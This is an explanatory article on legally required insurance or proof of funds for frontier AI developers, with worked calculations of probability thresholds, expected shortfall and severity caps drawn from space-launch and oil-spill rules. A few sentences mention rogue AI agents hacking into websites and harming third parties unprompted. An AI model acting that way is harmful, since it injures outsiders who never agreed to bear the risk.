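# Financial responsibility rules for frontier AI developers: probability thresholds, severity caps and tail-expectation measures

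## Why would an AI developer have to prove in advance that it can pay for harm?

A financial-responsibility rule legally requires a person or company to show in advance that they can pay for harm they may cause, up to a stated sum called the required amount. The most common version applies to motorists. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for them in 1927, and every other US state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Tanker owners, nuclear operators and companies that launch rockets have similar duties, which they can usually meet by buying insurance, posting collateral or showing enough assets of their own.

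Requiring proof of insurance in advance can keep uninsured operators out of a market. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers that lack insurance for spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. The ships could no longer unload, their owners stopped taking the cargo, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

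Legal scholars have debated since at least 2024 whether insurance could play a similar role for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Among these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI have drawn the most attention for their finances and insurance.

### Owing money and being able to pay it

Four legal ideas are easily confused here, and a road accident shows how they differ. When a driver hits a pedestrian, liability law determines whether the driver owes the pedestrian anything, and how much. Insurance is a contract under which another company pays that debt. A financial-responsibility rule is the statute that forbids driving without insurance or some other proof of ability to pay. A capital requirement, which banks also face, makes the insurer hold enough funds of its own to survive a bad year. Capital requirements mostly protect people who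 already have a contract with the firm, such as depositors and policyholders, whereas financial-responsibility rules protect people like the pedestrian, who have no such contract.

A financial responsibility rule makes existing liability collectable but creates no new liability, so it depends on liability law working. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to a panel advising California on frontier AI. The panel's draft had suggested that incentives to insure might by themselves make companies bear the costs they impose on others. They replied that a company that does not expect to be held liable in court has no reason to buy insurance. Requiring it to buy insurance would not help much, because premiums would no longer reflect the risk. Even a $100 billion fund would pay nothing to the victims of an AI agent that nobody had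 instructed to do harm if negligence law gave them no claim.

### A company cannot lose more than it has

The standard argument against relying on victims to sue after the event comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Other people bear any losses above those assets, so the threat of liability for those losses does not deter the company.

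Suppose a company with assets A spends x on precautions, and an accident, which has probability p(x), would cause a loss L. The best x for society minimises x + p(x) × L. The company can never pay out more than A, so it minimises x + p(x) × min(L, A). The two sums are equal when L is no more than A. When L is larger, the company chooses its precautions as if the loss were exactly A.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a product with a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. Its engineers propose a safeguard that would cut the loss to $50 billion without changing the chance of an accident. The safeguard would save the public 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year on average. The company would save nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it. It expects to pay 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, with or without the safeguard.

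A different safeguard that halved the chance of the accident would also save the public $500 million a year, and it would save the company $50 million. So a judgment-proof company keeps some incentive to prevent accidents, in this case a tenth as strong as it should be. But it has no financial reason to make a very large accident smaller unless it can bring the loss below $10 billion.

Shavell showed that the same company also has too little reason to insure. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $1 billion a year, but without a policy the company expects to pay only $100 million a year. The other $900 million would buy protection for strangers, and few boards would choose to spend it. This is the main economic argument for making cover compulsory. Once the company must carry the full cover, the engineers' first safeguard cuts its annual premium by $500 million, which gives it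 a reason to install the safeguard.

That last step holds only if the insurer can see the safeguard and price it. An insurer that cannot see it charges the same premium either way, and the insured company may then take even less care than before, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats the outcome as a contest between the two effects: insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions outweigh the carelessness that the cover invites. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though he reports that the company did not fund the research.)

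The example also leaves out other reasons a developer might be careful or careless. Managers fear bankruptcy for their own sake, founders may care about strangers, and a bad accident drives customers away. But Trout lists over-optimism, competition for market share and the hope of a government rescue, any of which could make a developer careless even if it had plenty of money. A financial-responsibility rule is a remedy for the particular gap in incentives that Shavell identifies.

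### Customers can bargain and strangers cannot

The gap harms third parties most, meaning people who are neither the developer nor its customers and who never agreed to bear the risk. A bank that buys access to a model can test it first, ask for a promise of compensation, demand a lower price or go to a competitor. Developers' contracts often limit what they owe business customers, but a bank that signs one at least knows what it has accepted. According to CSIS, these limits shift the remaining risk to the businesses that use the models, and from them to consumers.

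The owner of a website that an AI agent breaks into has not signed a contract allocating liability for the harm. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, published in October 2026, lists rogue agents hacking into websites first among recent incidents. Weil and Arnold would let developers, users and intermediaries divide liability among themselves by contract almost freely, but they make a notable exception for third-party harm because a victim with no contract had no chance to negotiate.

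Customers leave a company whose product injures them, which gives the company some reason to prevent that harm. Trout therefore finds that insurers have much less to correct in product accidents and small risks than in catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. So a financial-responsibility rule for AI is most justified for harm to strangers. A developer's inability to refund its own subscribers is a smaller problem, and subscribers can partly protect themselves against it.

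### What the developers could pay

Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss, and their means changed greatly in 2026. The best evidence concerns Anthropic, because it went public. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure required before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the passage reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026. The share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion was to go to the company, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. The company's proceeds and its June holdings total roughly $211 billion,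 not counting whatever it earned or spent after June.

With $211 billion instead of the $10 billion in Shavell's problem, a company that cuts a $100 billion loss to $50 billion saves the whole $50 billion, so it has the right incentive. Anthropic is therefore not judgment-proof for losses in the tens of billions. But cutting a $2 trillion loss to $1 trillion still saves it nothing, because it could not pay either amount in full. The problem now arises only at larger losses for Anthropic, while a smaller developer with a few hundred million dollars would still save nothing by cutting a $100 billion loss to $50 billion.

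But others also have claims on that cash. A week after the first filing, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which filled in figures the company had left blank. It listed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations and estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed commitments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). "Substantially all" of the $895.4 billion is for computing and infrastructure, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported.

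These bills fall due over many years, and Anthropic expects to pay them out of revenue, which came to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A catastrophic accident could stop that revenue if customers left or a government ordered the models offline. Many of the bills would remain because most of the company's cloud contracts are noncancelable, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi.

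In an American bankruptcy, people with damages claims generally rank as unsecured creditors, alongside suppliers with unpaid contracts and behind any lender that holds collateral. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has $200 billion in cash and owes $200 billion to victims and $400 billion to suppliers. If all these claims rank equally, each creditor recovers a third of what it is owed, and victims go short by $133 billion even though the company had enough cash to pay them in full on the day of the accident. Courts might well allow suppliers less than the face value of their contracts, but a large bank balance is still weaker protection than money the company may spend only on victims' claims.

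A high market value would not help a developer much in paying for a disaster. Anthropic's market value reached around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and a company can ordinarily raise money for a settlement by issuing stock. But if its own product had caused the disaster, its share price would fall just when it needed to sell shares. Large damages cases can also run for years, and ordinary liability law doesn't stop a company from spending its cash in the meantime, or from running its riskiest work through a subsidiary that owns very little.

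There are fewer public figures for OpenAI, and they are older. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the *Financial Times* in October 2025, put OpenAI's investor funds at roughly $60 billion and reported that the company was considering a form of self-insurance, in which it would pay claims from that money. If the company actually sets the money aside, self-insurance can count as proof that it can pay. However, self-insurance brings in no outside money and gives no outsider a stake in checking how careful the company is.

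### What insurers will sell

According to the same report, which relies on unnamed sources, OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. That would cover 0.3% of the $100 billion loss in the example. CSIS was still citing the figure in 2026 to argue that frontier developers cannot fully insure even the lawsuits they already face. Anthropic, meanwhile, was using its own funds to help pay for a $1.5 billion settlement.

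Anthropic gave its prospective investors a similar warning about the future. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* summarises the company's disclosure that its existing insurance policies might not cover every liability arising from misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies about to sell shares have good reason to list whatever might go wrong, so a risk disclosure on its own would be weak evidence.

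George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that at that scale "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The newspaper reports that the reinsurer Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million. CSIS puts the ceiling across the specialist market at $25 million to $50 million for each insured company. Specialist insurers also told the newspaper that the biggest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have policies to sell, so their estimate may be too high, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the cover on offer.

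Ordinary business insurance is also covering less AI-related damage. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS, which cites the news site The Information. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that counted 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. These are the standard policies that pay when a business injures outsiders or damages their property, so the exclusions apply to the cover that an injured third party would rely on.

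Once an exclusion is approved, an insurer can choose whether to add it at the next renewal. Most current policies don't mention AI, and lawyers and insurers generally read them as covering it. The exclusions also concern every business that uses AI, not just the few that develop frontier models. They could affect developers indirectly. If a hospital's insurer refuses to pay for harm done by an AI system and the hospital can't pay either, the patient's lawyers have one more reason to pursue the company that built the model.

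Insurers have reasons for pulling back. They cannot easily see which models a client runs or how well it controls them, and they have little loss history to use in setting prices. Thousands of businesses also rely on the same few models, so one failure could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers depend on most clients avoiding large losses in a year when a few suffer them. The specialist policies that do cover AI may also exclude the worst events. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the client cannot explain. Anthropic itself concedes that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

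### The law so far

As of November 2026, no American statute appears to require a frontier developer to carry insurance or show that it has assets to cover harm to third parties. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Both contain a severity trigger, a level of harm that determines which risks a developer must plan for, but neither requires the developer to set money aside. CSIS found no federal framework for insuring AI deployments. It recommends that legislators create a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, and Trout and others favour compulsory insurance for frontier developers, but both ideas remain proposals.

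A legislature writing a financial-responsibility rule would have to choose a required amount, which is difficult because an accident might cost more than insurers will cover. A $50 million requirement would be easy to insure but would change nothing for a company with $200 billion in the bank. No developer could meet a $5 trillion requirement, so it would amount to a ban. Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure that risk in advance, and they prefer liability partly because courts act after the harm, when the facts are known. A financial-responsibility rule has to set the amount before any harm occurs, because its purpose is to have the money ready. The legislature could pick the loss that a developer would exceed only with some very small probability, name a fixed sum, or work from the average size of the worst losses.

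## How does each kind of rule turn a risk into a dollar amount?

A regulator can apply each of these methods to the same loss distribution, which lists the amounts a developer's accidents might cost third parties in a year and the probability of each. The table below shows a loss distribution for an invented developer.

| Third-party losses in the year | Probability | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|
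| $0 | 98.9% | $0 |
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million |
| $20 billion | 0.09% | $18 million |
| $1,000 billion | 0.01% | $100 million |

The figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's risk. Later sections reuse them so readers can compare the rules on one case. A serious estimate would be expensive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that issuing a catastrophe bond for frontier AI, whose buyers would lose their money if a named disaster happened, would first require a costly risk assessment. A real distribution would also contain far more than four amounts, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

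The expected loss is the sum of the last column, $128 million. In symbols, if each loss xᵢ has probability pᵢ, then E[X] = Σ pᵢ × xᵢ. If the same year happened 10,000 times, we would expect 9,890 years with no losses outside the company, 100 with losses of $1 billion each, nine with losses of $20 billion each, and one with losses of $1,000 billion. The total is $1,280 billion, or $128 million a year on average.

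That one terrible year accounts for $1,000 billion of the $1,280 billion expected loss, or 78%. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much or most of the expected loss. The worst case matters less for some other catastrophes. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper in a journal of the Casualty Actuarial Society, gives a table of hurricane losses with an average annual loss of $278,000. The worst storm, a Category 5 hurricane, has a 0.3% chance each year and would cost $15 million, so it contributes $45,000, or 16% of the average. The much weaker Category 2 storm contributes twice as much because it is ten times as likely. An analyst who misjudged the Category 5 storm would still get the average roughly right, whereas a mistake about the 0.01% event would distort the whole estimate for the invented developer.

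The expected loss of $128 million is roughly what an insurer would charge for full cover before adding its costs and profit, but it would be too low as a required amount. In any year, the developer causes either no losses or at least $1 billion, so $128 million would fall short in every year with an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses rocket launches, similarly pointed out in a report to Congress that the average number of casualties does not show how bad an extreme accident could be (FAA, 2021).

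### The exceedance curve

Regulators who care about extreme accidents therefore convert the distribution into an exceedance curve, EP(x) = P(X > x), which gives the probability that losses X will exceed each amount x. For the invented developer, the curve goes down in steps.

| If the developer has this much available (x) | Chance that losses exceed it |
|---|---|
| Less than $1 billion | 1.1% |
| $1 billion to just under $20 billion | 0.1% |
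| $20 billion to just under $1,000 billion | 0.01% |
| $1,000 billion or more | 0% |

The top figure adds the probabilities of all three accidents (1% + 0.09% + 0.01%), and each lower row drops the accident that the developer can now pay for. Insurers often convert these probabilities to a return period, which is one divided by the annual probability. An amount with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any given year, including the next one, has a return period of 1,000 years.

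The area under the curve equals the expected loss. The first step is $1 billion wide and 1.1% high, the second is $19 billion wide and 0.1% high, and the third is $980 billion wide and 0.01% high. Their areas are $11 million, $19 million and $98 million, which again add up to $128 million. Two developers can have the same expected loss but very differently shaped curves if one has frequent small accidents and the other has a rare enormous one.

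Past losses alone are rarely enough to estimate the far end of such a curve. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, a guide to the catastrophe models that insurers use, explains that extreme events have left too few historical losses, so modellers build the estimate from scientific principles instead. The FAA similarly simulates thousands of ways a rocket launch could fail, works out where each piece of debris would land, and counts the resulting casualties. Each simulated accident has a probability, so the agency can add these up to get the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.

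The FAA then has to choose a dollar value for each casualty, and anyone writing an AI rule would have to do the same. The FAA's report uses $3 million, a figure from 1988, although a study for the agency suggested roughly doubling it. In 2016, the Department of Transportation used $9.6 million per death to judge whether safety measures were worth their cost. The FAA considers this figure unsuitable for insurance because it reflects what people would pay to be safer, whereas insurance has to cover what victims could claim. For an AI accident that killed 100,000 people, the lower figure gives $300 billion and the higher one $960 billion, and regulators would still have to choose a formula for the required amount.

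The regulator also has to decide what counts as one loss. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* separates the curve for the largest single loss in a year from the curve for the year's total. If a developer caused three unrelated $1 billion accidents in one year, they would count as $1 billion on the first curve and $3 billion on the second. The two curves are nearly the same when a second accident in the same year is very unlikely. The FAA sets an amount for each launch, so it avoids this question, but a developer whose model runs continuously has no obvious equivalent of a launch. The invented developer's figures are yearly totals.

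### An amount set by probability

Under a probability threshold, the regulator chooses a small probability α and requires enough money that the probability of losses exceeding it is at most α. If X is the loss, the required amount is the smallest x for which P(X > x) ≤ α. Statisticians call this amount a quantile, and in finance it is called value at risk.

Suppose the regulator chooses α = 0.5%, which makes the required amount the 99.5% quantile. The invented developer would have a 1.1% chance of running short with anything less than $1 billion, but only a 0.1% chance with exactly $1 billion. The required amount is therefore $1 billion, the smallest amount that keeps the chance of running short within 0.5%.

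The 10,000 imagined years give the same answer. If the regulator takes the worst half a percent of them, which is 50 years, the mildest year in that group has losses of $1 billion. The sizes of the other 49 losses don't affect the answer. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe value at risk as the minimum loss in the worst cases, and find it strange that financial risk managers ask about this minimum more often than anything else. Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić (2018), in *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage*, explain that for banks and insurers, such a test amounts to checking whether the probability of default stays within the limit.

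American law already contains a rule of this kind. eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions* defines a launch company's maximum probable loss as the greatest loss "reasonably expected" to result from the launch. A loss from harm to third parties counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. For government property and personnel, the threshold is one in 100,000.

The choice of threshold can matter more than anything else in the calculation. If the regulator applied a threshold of one in ten million to the invented developer's year, the required amount would rise from $1 billion to $1,000 billion, because even the worst accident on the list is a thousand times more likely than that threshold.

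### An amount set by the average of the worst losses

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the same worst 0.5% of cases, rather than the smallest loss among them. When losses follow a continuous distribution, *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) defines it as E[X | X ≥ q], the average of all losses at or above the quantile q.

That formula gives too low a figure for the invented developer, whose losses come in discrete amounts. The quantile is $1 billion, and losses of $1 billion or more have a probability of 1.1%, over twice the 0.5% the regulator wanted to examine. Averaging all of them gives $128 million ÷ 1.1%, or about $11.6 billion, which is too low because it includes too many of the milder accidents.

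Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, solve this by counting only as much of the lump at the boundary as is needed to fill the chosen fraction. With losses written as positive numbers, their definition becomes:

ES = [ Σ pᵢ × xᵢ over losses above q + q × (α − P(X > q)) ] ÷ α

For the invented developer the calculation runs as follows, in billions of dollars:

- The $1,000 billion loss contributes 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1.
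- The $20 billion loss contributes 0.0009 × 20 = 0.018.
- These two losses use up 0.1 percentage points of the 0.5%. The remaining 0.4 points come from the $1 billion loss, which contributes 0.004 × 1 = 0.004.
- The sum is 0.122, and dividing by 0.005 gives 24.4.

In the 10,000-year example, the worst 50 years are the one with a $1,000 billion loss, all nine with $20 billion losses, and 40 of the 100 with $1 billion losses. Those losses total $1,220 billion, so the expected shortfall, which is the average over the 50 years, is $24.4 billion.

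A regulator of AI would probably need this correction. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* notes that models built from a limited set of scenarios produce lumpy distributions. (Conditional value at risk is another name for expected shortfall.) A panel of experts that listed five or ten possible AI disasters would produce a very lumpy one. The definition also assumes that the average is finite, which is not true for some extremely heavy tails.

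### An amount set by law or by a worst case

Under a fixed-sum rule, the law sets an amount c, and every developer it covers must have that amount available. A severity cap uses c as an upper limit on an amount R that the regulator has calculated in some other way, so the developer must have min(c, R) available.

With a cap of $500 million, the invented developer would need $500 million under either measure, since the probability threshold gives $1 billion and expected shortfall gives $24.4 billion. A fixed sum of $500 million would give the same result here, but it would also require $500 million from a small developer whose calculated amount was only $50 million, which a cap would leave unchanged. The launch rules use a cap. According to the FAA, a company never has to buy more than $500 million of third-party cover, or more than the world market offers at a reasonable cost, whatever its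 maximum probable loss.

A worst-scenario rule requires the developer to be able to pay for the most expensive accident on a list. If S is the list and L(s) is the loss in scenario s, the required amount is the largest L(s) for any s in S. Koch-Medina and colleagues describe the corresponding test for financial firms, in which a firm must not default in any of a chosen set of scenarios but there is no limit on what happens in the others.

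The US rules for offshore oil base the required coverage on a worst-case spill, up to a cap. Under the regulation, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, the operator of a well estimates how much oil would escape in the first 24 hours if nothing held it back, then multiplies that by four. The operator looks up the result in *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes*, a table from the federal Bureau of Ocean Energy Management. A well on the outer continental shelf that might release 20,000 barrels on the first day has a worst case of 80,000 barrels, for which the table requires $105 million. The operator does not have to estimate how likely the blowout is. Anything above 105,000 barrels requires $150 million, which is the maximum under the provision in FindLaw's *How much OSFR must I demonstrate?*

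For the invented developer, the worst scenario gives $1,000 billion, but that amount depends on who writes the list of scenarios. If the regulator left out the $1,000 billion accident as too speculative, the required amount would fall to $20 billion, even though the developer's actual risk had not changed. Engineers can estimate a well's flow rate, but nothing comparable limits how bad an imagined AI accident can be.

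### What the regulator has to know

For the same developer, the four methods give amounts from $0.5 billion to $1,000 billion. They also require different amounts of information, which becomes clear when the estimate of the worst accident changes. The last two columns below show the results if that accident is twice as likely as in the original table (0.02% instead of 0.01%) or twice as costly ($2,000 billion instead of $1,000 billion).

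| Method | Required amount | Worst accident twice as likely | Worst accident twice as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity cap of $500 million | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Probability threshold, 99.5% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.5% | $24.4 billion | $44.4 billion | $44.4 billion |
| Worst scenario | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $2,000 billion |
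| *For comparison: expected loss* | $0.128 billion | $0.228 billion | $0.228 billion |

To apply the probability threshold, the regulator needs only one point on the exceedance curve, the smallest amount for which the chance of a larger loss is 0.5% or less. The regulator can still arrive at $1 billion even if its estimates of the curve beyond that point are badly wrong.

Calculating expected shortfall requires the size and probability of every loss in the worst 0.5% of outcomes. Here $20 billion of the $24.4 billion comes from the accident with a one in 10,000 chance of happening, and a regulator would have the least evidence for that number.

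The worst-scenario rule requires an estimate of how much the worst accident would cost but not of its probability, so the amount is the same whether that accident has a one-in-10,000 or a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. A fixed sum requires neither estimate, at least once the law is in force. The legislators who choose the sum may well have some idea of the risk, but nobody has to write it down or defend it.

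## What happens when the amount is set by probability?

Commercial space launch is the best-documented case of a probability threshold used to protect third parties. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, a company seeking a US launch licence must buy insurance, or otherwise show that it can pay, for the "maximum probable loss" to third parties and government property. Congress adopted that standard in 1988 without attaching a number to "probable", and the FAA later set the numbers by regulation.

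### From a failed rocket to a dollar figure

The calculation starts from the exceedance curve for casualties that the FAA builds from simulated accidents. The simulations cover each moment of the flight and each way the vehicle might behave after a fault, with separate models for people outdoors and indoors. They count serious injuries as well as deaths, but generally leave out toxic fumes and distant blast effects because other safety rules limit them.

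The FAA finds the number of casualties at the one-in-ten-million point on that curve, multiplies it by $3 million and adds an amount for property damage. That amount was usually 25% of the casualty cost, according to *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Suppose simulations of a launch put the chance of 12 or more casualties at exactly one in ten million, and the chance of 13 or more just below that. Twelve casualties at $3 million each come to $36 million, and property damage adds $9 million, so the company must have $45 million available. For comparison, GAO reports that the five licences the FAA issued in 2016 required between $10 million and $99 million, with an average of about $51 million. At the example's $3.75 million per casualty, including property damage, that average corresponds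 to about 14 people killed or seriously hurt.

The FAA uses its looser threshold of one in 100,000 for government property and personnel, because government staff working on a launch have accepted more risk than the public has.

The FAA then caps required third-party cover at $500 million, or at the market limit if that is lower. The eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* adds a $100 million cap for government property and lets the FAA decide what counts as a reasonable cost. In practice, the $500 million cap has rarely limited the amount required. GAO's first examination of the system, *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), found that active licences required $99 million on average and $267 million at most. Insurers were generally willing to sell up to $500 million of cover per launch, for a premium of about 1% or less of the amount covered.

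The market limit could matter more after an accident. Insurers and brokers told GAO that one very costly launch failure could quickly raise prices and reduce the available coverage, possibly below the amounts the FAA requires. The limit could then lower the required amount just after an accident had shown launches to be more dangerous than insurers thought.

The regulations also protect the money once a company has arranged it. An insurer must pay even if the launch company goes bankrupt, stops paying its premiums or breaks the terms of its policy. If the policy has a deductible, the company must put that sum in escrow or show that it has the sum free of other obligations. Similar rules would help when an AI developer's suppliers have claims on the same cash as its victims.

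### Where one in ten million came from

The FAA explained its threshold in a 1996 proposal. Federal launch sites had such strict safety rules that the chance of a launch injuring any third party should be no more than about one in a million. If the FAA had set the threshold there, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and nobody would have needed insurance. The agency decided Congress could not have intended this, so it chose one in ten million, which would produce a "reasonable and measurable" requirement.

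So the FAA picked the probability to get an amount it found acceptable. An industry panel that the agency convened objected in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), arguing that the threshold had no basis in actuarial science and recommending one in a million instead. The FAA had told the panel that, with present-day launches, the looser threshold was unlikely to reduce the amounts to almost nothing, but it could still reduce them a lot. If the invented launch had a one-in-a-million chance of five or more casualties, its required amount would fall from $45 million to about $19 million.

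Many of the panel's members came from launch companies, which would save money on insurance under the looser rule. The panel is right about where the threshold came from, but one in a million is no better justified. The panel argued that one in a million would match the safety limit for each individual near a launch, but conceded that the two probabilities measure different things. The safety limit applies to the chance that a particular person is hurt, while the insurance threshold applies to the chance that everyone's combined losses exceed the insurance.

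The panel also cited the safety record of roughly 1,000 US launches since 1986, with no injuries to uninvolved members of the public. This record is good evidence that launches rarely hurt bystanders, but it is far too short to test a threshold of one in ten million. If the true chance of losses exceeding the required amount were one in 10,000 per launch, a thousand times higher than the FAA intends, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing no such accident in 1,000 launches.

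### What the auditors found

Until the mid-2010s, the FAA based its estimate on a single breakup instead of simulating thousands of accidents. It calculated the area the debris would hit, used the population density to estimate casualties, and multiplied by 1.5 near the launch site to allow for fires and collapsing buildings. It then added 50% to the cost of the casualties for property damage.

GAO criticised each part of this method in 2012. Insurers and risk modellers told the auditors that $3 million per casualty was probably too low, and that property damage should not be a fixed percentage of casualty costs. A rocket could destroy an expensive building without hurting anyone. The most serious criticism was of the method's reliance on a single accident scenario. One modeller said an event with less than a one-in-ten-million chance would probably cause significantly more casualties than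 the FAA's method predicted. A single scenario does not produce an exceedance curve, so it is hard to see how the FAA could have known that its estimate corresponded to a probability of one in ten million.

FAA officials replied that their method was simple and erred on the side of requiring too much insurance. They said it had always given higher amounts than the alternatives they compared it with, but they had not documented the comparisons, so GAO could not check them. They also doubted that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate when its input probabilities were rough estimates. The experts GAO interviewed disagreed about this. One thought that nobody understood launch failures well enough to model them as credibly as hurricanes. Another thought that credible models were possible, and a third suggested that nobody had built them because the government's promise of coverage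 had removed the need.

The FAA had been funding research on a better method since 2003. It switched to the simulations in April 2015 by its own account, or April 2016 according to GAO, and reduced the addition for property damage from 50% to 25%. That reduction alone lowers a requirement by a sixth. The average requirement fell from $99 million in January 2012 to $51 million in 2016, but the two averages cover different licences, and the new method may explain only part of the fall.

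In its 2018 review, GAO welcomed the simulations but found that the FAA had not reconsidered its thresholds when it adopted the new method. The threshold determines how much of the risk the launch company insures and how much it leaves to the government. If a new model halves the amount at the one-in-ten-million point, more of the risk moves to the government even though nobody has decided that it should. Congress had told the FAA in 2015 to check this balance, but the agency said it lacked the resources. It also had not estimated how the new method would affect premiums or the government's exposure.

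Eight years later, GAO still lists three of its four 2018 recommendations as open, including the one on the thresholds, which the FAA had said it would need until April 2026 to address. GAO closed the fourth after the FAA replied in May 2026 that it now prefers one simulation tool for all launches. In 2021, officials said they had determined with an advisory committee that the cost of a casualty should rise to $5 million, but the 2024 panel recommended keeping it at $3 million. Because casualties account for most of the calculated amount, the higher figure would raise many requirements by around two-thirds.

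Outsiders also have trouble checking the numbers. The FAA panel asked for full access to the contractor's reports on the simulation tool, and the agency refused. The panel asked the agency to publish the method and tell each company what determined its requirement.

### Who pays above the amount

An accident can cost more than the maximum probable loss. Under U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the federal government may pay third-party claims above the company's required insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. GAO put that limit at $3.1 billion for 2017. If a launch with $50 million of insurance caused $2 billion of damage to third parties, the government could pay the other $1.95 billion.

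However, the government owes nothing until Congress provides the money. The Secretary of Transportation must survey the damage and report to Congress. Once a court determination indicates that liability may exceed the required insurance, the president has 90 days to propose a compensation plan, which Congress does not have to approve. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) puts "indemnification" in quotation marks because a promise to consider paying is not indemnification in the ordinary sense. Some insurance companies told GAO that they expected the government to pay anyway. That expectation was untested when GAO looked in 2012, because no claim from a commercial launch had reached a government's layer of cover in any country.

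Congress has repeatedly renewed the arrangement, most recently in the defence act that President Biden signed in December 2024. That act moved the expiry date from September 30, 2025 to September 30, 2028 (SpacePolicyOnline.com, *Biden Signs the FY2025 NDAA*), so the arrangement is still in force in November 2026. For losses above the government's layer, the launch company or whoever else is legally liable is responsible again, and victims depend on what that party owns.

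### One failure in 200 for insurers

The European Union applies a much looser probability threshold to insurance companies. Under its Solvency II directive, adopted in 2009 and in force since 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of absorbing its losses over the next year, including losses from bad investments as well as large claims. Like other capital requirements, the rule mainly protects the firm's own customers, but it uses the same quantile that gave the invented developer's $1 billion.

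The directive sets the level so that ruin occurs no more than once in every 200 cases. British regulators had already used a 99.5% standard over one year. If 1,000 insurers each held exactly the required capital, about five would be expected to run out in a year. A stricter standard would mean fewer failures, but shareholders would have to provide more capital and customers would probably pay more for their policies. No calculation shows that one in 200 is the right compromise, so this threshold, like the FAA's, is a judgement.

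Insurance supervisors can also step in before the money runs out. An insurer that falls below its required capital must submit a recovery plan within two months and normally has six months to meet the requirement again. This works when losses build up gradually or the insurer starts with plenty of capital. A rocket that falls on a town causes its losses all at once, before a supervisor can step in, and an AI accident might do the same.

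Neither threshold would work well in the other industry. If the chance of any third-party casualty from a launch is about one in a million, a 99.5% rule would require no insurance. An insurer that had to survive every loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of occurring would need a reliable estimate of losses far beyond any in its records. A regulator therefore needs to consider the pattern of losses in its own industry before adopting a percentage from another.

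### Losses beyond the threshold do not count

At 99.5%, the invented developer must have $1 billion available, and as the previous section showed, doubling the size or probability of its $1,000 billion accident does not change that. Even if that accident became 41 times as likely, rising from 0.01% to 0.41% a year, the chance of losing more than $1 billion would be 0.5%, which the 99.5% threshold still allows. The required amount would stay at $1 billion, while the expected loss would rise from $128 million to more than $4.1 billion a year.

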